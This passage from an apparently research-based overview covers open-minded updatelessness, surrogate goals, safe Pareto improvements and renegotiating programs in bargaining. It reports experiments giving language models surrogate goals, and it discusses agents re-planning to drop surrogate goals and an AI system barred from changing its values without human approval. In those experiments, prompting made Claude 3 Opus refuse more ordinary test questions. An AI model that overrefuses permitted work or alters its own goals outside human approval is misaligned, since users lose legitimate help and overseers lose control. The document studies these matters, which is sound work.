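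Then her opponent goes straight. Alice had thought this impossible, but she now realises that some drivers may go straight whatever they predict. Macé and colleagues call such drivers "crazy", although they could simply have unusual preferences or earlier commitments. Alice asks what probability *p* she should have assigned, before the game, to meeting one. Always going straight would have given her −10*p* on average, and planning to swerve against a driver who goes straight would have given her −1, so she swerves if *p* is above 10 per cent.

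If Alice decides that *p* should have been one half, going straight would have averaged −5, so she swerves. If she decides that it should have been 5 per cent, going straight would have averaged −0.5, so she keeps going and crashes, even though she can see the other car coming. An agent that re-planned freely would swerve in both cases. Open-mindedness therefore lets Alice abandon plans based on an incomplete view of the world, but not gambles she would have taken anyway.

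One objection is that any way out weakens a commitment. An ordinary opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded can go straight on purpose to make her aware of crazy drivers, so that she swerves and he wins. He would have swerved if she were closed-minded. Threats have the same weakness if a target can make the threatener reconsider by refusing in a way the threatener had not imagined.

Macé and colleagues accept that Alice can be exploited in this way, but reply that her policy is still the best one by the beliefs she now thinks she should have had. If she had known about crazy drivers from the beginning, she would have chosen to swerve, and ordinary opponents would have taken advantage of that too. They also describe a version in which an agent refuses to reconsider if doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, that agent always goes straight and crashes into every crazy driver.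 They don't think avoiding exploitation justifies these crashes.

The reply is convincing if Alice's revised beliefs are reasonable. With *p* at one half, she loses 1 in every game by being open-minded and 5 on average by being closed-minded. But if only 5 per cent of drivers are really crazy, and she chose one half for lack of a better estimate, she loses 1 per game when she could have lost an average of 0.5 by being closed-minded. Opponents would also have a reason to invent strange behaviour to make her overestimate how common it is, which could start another commitment race. The reply therefore depends heavily on how an agent should set its revised beliefs, which Macé and colleagues leave open. They also note that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if others found closed-minded policies easier to simulate and therefore to believe.

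### What the counterpart has to observe

A counterpart needs to distinguish a permitted change of plan from an excuse, and some of these designs make that much harder than others.

| Design | What permits a change | What the counterpart has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic commitment | Another plan that keeps the promised probability | How the agent plans, or its results over many deals |
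| Right to withdraw | Payment of the agreed penalty | That the money is secure and arrives |
| Release | The word of someone with standing | That the agent checks who is speaking |
| Open-minded updatelessness | A possibility the agent had not thought of | What the agent had thought of before, and how it revises its beliefs |

The right to withdraw is the easiest to check. The buyer doesn't need to know why the supplier withdrew, and a program that holds the money can pay the penalty automatically.

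A release is also fairly easy to confirm, because the buyer knows whether it released the supplier. Someone else could still cancel in the buyer's name, but requiring a signed message from the buyer, which ordinary code can check, would prevent most of this.

A probabilistic commitment is hard to check from results alone. If a supplier promises a 90 per cent chance of delivery and the goods do not arrive, the buyer can't tell bad luck from a change of mind. Ten deals help only a little. If the deals are independent, a supplier that keeps its promise has about a 7 per cent chance of failing three or more times, and one that delivers only 70 per cent of the time has about a 62 per cent chance. A buyer that treated three or more failures as proof of cheating would therefore miss more than a third of the 70 per cent suppliers and still accuse some honest ones. It would learn more by inspecting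 the planning program, provided the supplier could prove that this program was running and that its estimates were honest.

Open-minded updatelessness requires the most trust from a counterpart, because outsiders can't easily disprove an agent's claim that something never occurred to it. The agent could publish a list of the possibilities it had considered when it made its commitment, which would rule out some false excuses. But the list would also show opponents which surprises might make the agent reconsider.

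## Whether threats can be made less harmful without changing who gains

However carefully agents plan, some threats will fail, and some threateners will then carry them out. A few researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failed threats harmless. Their main idea is the surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threats target it instead of what the owner values.

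Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, the only result is a platinum sphere. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's post named it.

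Suppose an agent's owner would lose 50 if the agent yielded to a threat and 100 if the threatener carried it out. The agent refuses one time in five, and the threatener then always carries out the threat. The threatener gains 50 when the agent yields and loses 10 when it has to carry out the threat. Now suppose the owner gives the agent a surrogate goal, and the agent responds to threats against that goal exactly as it responded to the original threats.

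| | Threat against the original goal | Threat against the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields (80%) | Owner −50, threatener 50 | Owner −50, threatener 50 |
| Agent refuses (20%) | Owner −100, threatener −10 | Owner 0, threatener −10 |
| Average | Owner −60, threatener 38 | Owner −40, threatener 38 |

The owner's expected loss falls from 60 to 40, and the threatener does as well as before. The reduction comes entirely from the threats that fail. The owner still loses 40 on average to extortion, so Baumann suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

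### When a threatener would switch

The threatener has no reason to avoid the substitute if the agent responds equally to both threats, the threatener believes this, and carrying out the substitute threat is no worse for it than carrying out the original. If the agent refused threats against the substitute two times in five, for example, the threatener would average only 26 from them and would go back to threatening the original goal.

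Even slight doubts can have the same effect. If the threatener thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the surrogate goal is a bluff and that the agent would never yield to protect it, it will switch only if carrying out the substitute costs it less than about 5.6, rather than less than 10. If it puts the chance of a bluff at 5 per cent, it gains nothing by switching even if carrying out the substitute is free. With these numbers, the owner needs very strong proof of what its agent cares about, such as an attestation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements of this kind that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards.

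If the threatener has no doubts and both threats cost the same, it is indifferent between them and might still choose the original. The owner could make the substitute slightly more attractive. Alternatively, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could yield slightly less often to threats against the original goal. If the agent yielded to 78 per cent of these threats instead of 80, the threatener would average 36.8 from them and would prefer the substitute. But a threatener that did not know about surrogate goals would still threaten the original, and the owner's expected loss would be 61 instead of 60.

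Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it made them less profitable, threateners might target the original goal to punish agents for adopting a surrogate. If it made them more profitable, it would encourage extortion. This balance is hard to maintain because costs change. Platinum might become cheap, or too scarce for anyone to make the sphere in Baumann's example.

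The surrogate goal also must not interfere with the agent's behavior when nobody is making threats. Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs naturally, and suggests that the agent could be designed to care about it only when someone creates it as part of a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which he considers quite difficult.

### Safe Pareto improvements

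A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off than bargaining as before, whatever the outcome would have been. For example, two states could negotiate over a territory as they normally would, but agree that if the talks fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't have to agree on a fair division beforehand.

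Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), which considers owners who delegate a game to representatives. The owners can jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available actions and to value the outcomes differently than the owners do.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates a newer version with a game of Chicken. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game, except that a crash gives each driver −9. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects it to concede.

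The drivers now make a binding agreement to play Chicken on paper first. Each writes down "straight" or "swerve", and the agreement converts what they have written into real actions and payments:

| What they write | Usual payoffs | What they do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "straight", one "swerve" | 5 and 1 | The second driver concedes and they divide the 8 | 5 and 3 |
| Both "swerve" | 3 each | The second driver concedes and they divide the 8 | 4 each |
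| Both "straight" | −9 each | They crash with a 5 in 12 chance and otherwise both swerve | −2 each on average |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This never changes which choice is better for a driver, whatever it believes about the other, so the drivers have no reason to play differently. No result is worse for either driver than before.

The agreement keeps some risk of a crash so that both drivers will be willing to sign it. If it gave both drivers 4 when they both wrote "straight", each would do best to write "straight" every time, and they would always get 4. A driver who had expected to win 5 by intimidating the other would refuse to sign.

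Drivers without the option to concede can still gain by selling a bet to an outsider. Each driver writes down a move, but both agree to swerve regardless and to make payments that leave each with the payoff those moves would normally bring. If both write "straight", each pays the outsider 12 and is left with −9. An outsider who expects each driver to write "straight" one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, should be willing to pay up to two thirds of a unit for this bet. The drivers split the price, and nobody crashes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider cannot influence the game and that the drivers do not learn the price until they have played, because they might infer from it what to expect from each other.

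### Substitute threats and language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiments on giving language models a surrogate goal. As the substitute threat, the threatener says it will burn its own money, which costs it as much as spending the same sum on hurting the target. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive entry in its business directory. It threatens either to spend money on spreading damaging rumours or to burn the same amount. The model then decides whether to give in.

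The researchers compared three main methods:

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 further on scenarios in which the right response to a substitute threat was the usual response to the matching real threat.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asked the model whether a scenario contained a substitute threat. If it did, a separate prompt asked for a translation into the matching real threat. A third prompt then asked for a response to the translated scenario, with no mention of surrogate goals.

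They sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the substitute threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the real one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, with the three-step method slightly behind. Prompting did much worse with every model. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to real threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them noticeably. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 are less reliable because the model refused so many translations that only 55 scenarios remained.

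A surrogate goal should affect an agent's behavior only in response to threats. It should not, for instance, lead the agent to campaign against artworks that involve burning banknotes. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could stop money from burning. The table gives the approximate change in how often models stopped the burning.

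| Method | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with reasoning before the answer | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without reasoning | Over 10 points |

Prompting also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores.

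The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a plain prompt more accurately. Before testing the methods, the researchers changed the prompt to make the models' behaviour more varied, because some seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, which would have made matching the responses trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to.

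These results show that a model can respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one. The experiment did not test whether threateners would switch to harmless threats, because none of them had a choice between the two. It also limited the models' responses to giving in or refusing. A real business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

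### Programs that renegotiate

One agent can adopt a surrogate goal without the other's help. But if a program that demands 9 meets one that pays at most 4, they will go to court unless both accept an alternative. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study such clashes between programs that can read each other's code.

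In the main example, assistants A and B choose a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they do not agree on a slot, both get 0. Each assistant may insist on its favourite because it thinks the other will probably give way, and if both insist, they never meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step to whatever program an assistant would otherwise have used, which they call its default program:

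1. The assistant's program checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If it cannot, the default program decides as usual.
2. If both can renegotiate, each program works out what would happen if their defaults played each other.
3. If the result would be wasteful, each program looks up a replacement that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If both have chosen the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what their defaults would have done.

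Adding this step does not hurt an assistant if the other side does not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The assistant gets what it would have got anyway if the other program cannot renegotiate or the two replacements differ, and it does at least as well if the replacements match.

However, the assistants may now disagree about the replacement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore describe a more flexible version, in which each program lists a set of replacements it would accept. The list can depend on the rule the other program uses to make its own list. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. If they do not overlap, the default result stands.

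Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, this version guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, one where neither side can gain without the other losing. In the meeting example, that minimum is 1 for each assistant, which they can get by meeting in the third slot. In the earlier game of Chicken, it is also 1 each, compared with −10 in a crash.

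The first assistant can safely list the third slot because the second assistant would get no more from it than the 1 it would get by accepting the first slot, so it gains nothing by holding out. If the first assistant also listed a coin toss between the first two slots, worth 2 on average to each side, the second assistant would do better to refuse the first slot and wait for the coin toss. The first assistant would then be less likely to get its favourite.

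The guarantee may be worth very little to the target of a threat. Suppose the agent that threatens to sue can demand any payment up to 9. Among efficient outcomes, the worst for the target is to pay 9, and the worst for the agent is to receive nothing and not sue. Renegotiation then guarantees the agent at least 0, compared with −3 from suing, and limits the target's loss to 9, compared with 10 in court. The target may end up paying less than 9, but it is certain to save only 1.

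Letting the programs renegotiate repeatedly does not raise the players' guaranteed payoffs. Each player may expect the other to concede almost everything in the last round, and so offer only tiny improvements until then. If both do this, they end up barely above those payoffs.

### Going back to the original goal

A surrogate goal can fail if the agent re-plans. When someone threatens the surrogate goal, the owner loses 50 if the agent yields and nothing if it refuses. An agent that re-plans based only on its owner's original interests will therefore refuse. A threatener that foresees this will threaten the original goal instead, and the owner's expected loss will return to 60.

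Baumann acknowledges that an agent may want to delete its surrogate goal to avoid threats against that goal. It may also want to adopt another surrogate goal, because it now really cares about platinum spheres and would prefer that threats target something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, considered this instability a fatal flaw.

Baumann replies that the agent could commit to leaving its goals alone, for instance by also caring about keeping its new goals. He admits it is unclear how to build this in, since the agent might later have good reasons to change its goals. An updateless agent would not have to change its goals. It would yield to threats against the substitute because doing so was part of the best policy at the outset. Under Gauthier's later test, the agent should also yield in the example, because the owner loses 50 by yielding but would have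 expected to lose 60 without the surrogate goal.

The three-step method offers some protection of a different kind, because the model that decides whether to yield sees only the translated threat and so cannot reason that refusing would be harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the prompts partly for this reason. But an operator could still remove the translation step after a threat arrived, so a threatener would need proof that the step will stay in place.

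A strict ban on changing goals can also be introduced too early. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which developers forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a conflict cut the system off from all humans, it could not adopt a surrogate goal even when one would help. The agenda suggests an exception for this case, though it would have to be narrow enough that the system could not use it to justify other changes.

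### Threateners that ignore the substitute

A threatener may not know about the surrogate goal or believe in it. Baumann points out that the agent still cares about its original goal and will respond to threats against that goal as before, so the owner is no worse off than without the surrogate goal.

A threatener is harder to deflect if it understands the surrogate goal but has its own reasons to prefer threatening the original one. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers threateners that know better than their targets how much they would harm themselves by carrying out each threat, for example by damaging their own reputation. An owner who does not know this cannot choose a substitute that is equally attractive to every threatener. Burning money may suit a stranger who wants a payment, but a competitor that would win customers by running negative advertisements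 will prefer the advertisements. If the competitor would profit from running them anyway, its threat is what Schelling called a warning, which a surrogate goal cannot deflect.

A threatener might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as one in which a larger sphere is worse. A threatener that wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

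Surrogate goals are harder to use when a threat affects several people. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may still prefer to threaten her life. The relatives would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, and Baumann does not know how they could do this reliably.

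### More threats and harder bargaining

People may take more risks when failure harms them less. In the worked example, a 50% rise in the number of threats would erase the owner's entire benefit, because 1.5 × 40 is 60. A surrogate goal that leaves threats as profitable as before gives threateners no reason to make more of them. But if the owner makes the substitute more attractive to overcome doubts about its agent, it also makes extortion slightly more profitable.

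Agents that use these methods may also demand more. If a failed negotiation no longer leads to a real war, each side has less reason to compromise, and a counterpart that foresees this may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two requirements that might reassure the counterpart. The first is that the agent makes the same demands whether or not the counterpart takes part. The second is that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part.

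An agent that demands 60 per cent from everyone meets the first requirement, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it not expected most counterparts to renegotiate. Counterparts that cannot renegotiate then face a higher demand, and real conflict with them becomes more likely. Researchers have not settled which requirement counterparts would insist on.

The timing of a surrogate goal matters for the same reason. An agent that already has one when it decides what to demand has something to lose from threats, so it should choose cautiously. If its owner makes the demands first, knowing that failed threats will soon be harmless, the owner is likely to demand too much. The agenda therefore favours adopting a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. This does not fully solve the problem, because an owner who plans to adopt a surrogate goal in a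 few years may take more risks in the meantime.

### Agreeing on which improvement to use

Two players may both want a safe Pareto improvement but prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for such improvements in randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also generally made it harder to agree on an improvement, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other.

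The guarantee for renegotiating programs partly solves this, since players can secure the minimum payoffs without agreeing on an exact replacement beforehand. But each player must believe that the other will not punish it for adding harmless replacements to its list. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that punishment would be pointless, because these additions never make the other side worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because an agent might not examine its counterpart's program in detail and might bargain harder against anyone willing to renegotiate.

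The agenda also identifies a flaw in the more flexible program. The program offers its fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, even one that has raised its demands, so the counterpart has little to lose by raising them. Offering the fallback only if demands are unchanged appears to fix this, but the researchers have not yet formally confirmed it. The existing proof also assumes that both sides commit at the same time and can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold even if the two sides commit at different times.

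Oesterheld has raised the more basic problem that a surrogate goal may be better than an agent's usual response to threats but not better than every alternative. In the worked example, the owner would lose less if the agent never yielded, provided that this deterred more than 60 per cent of threateners. Renegotiation avoids part of this problem because an agent can add it to any program, including one that never yields.
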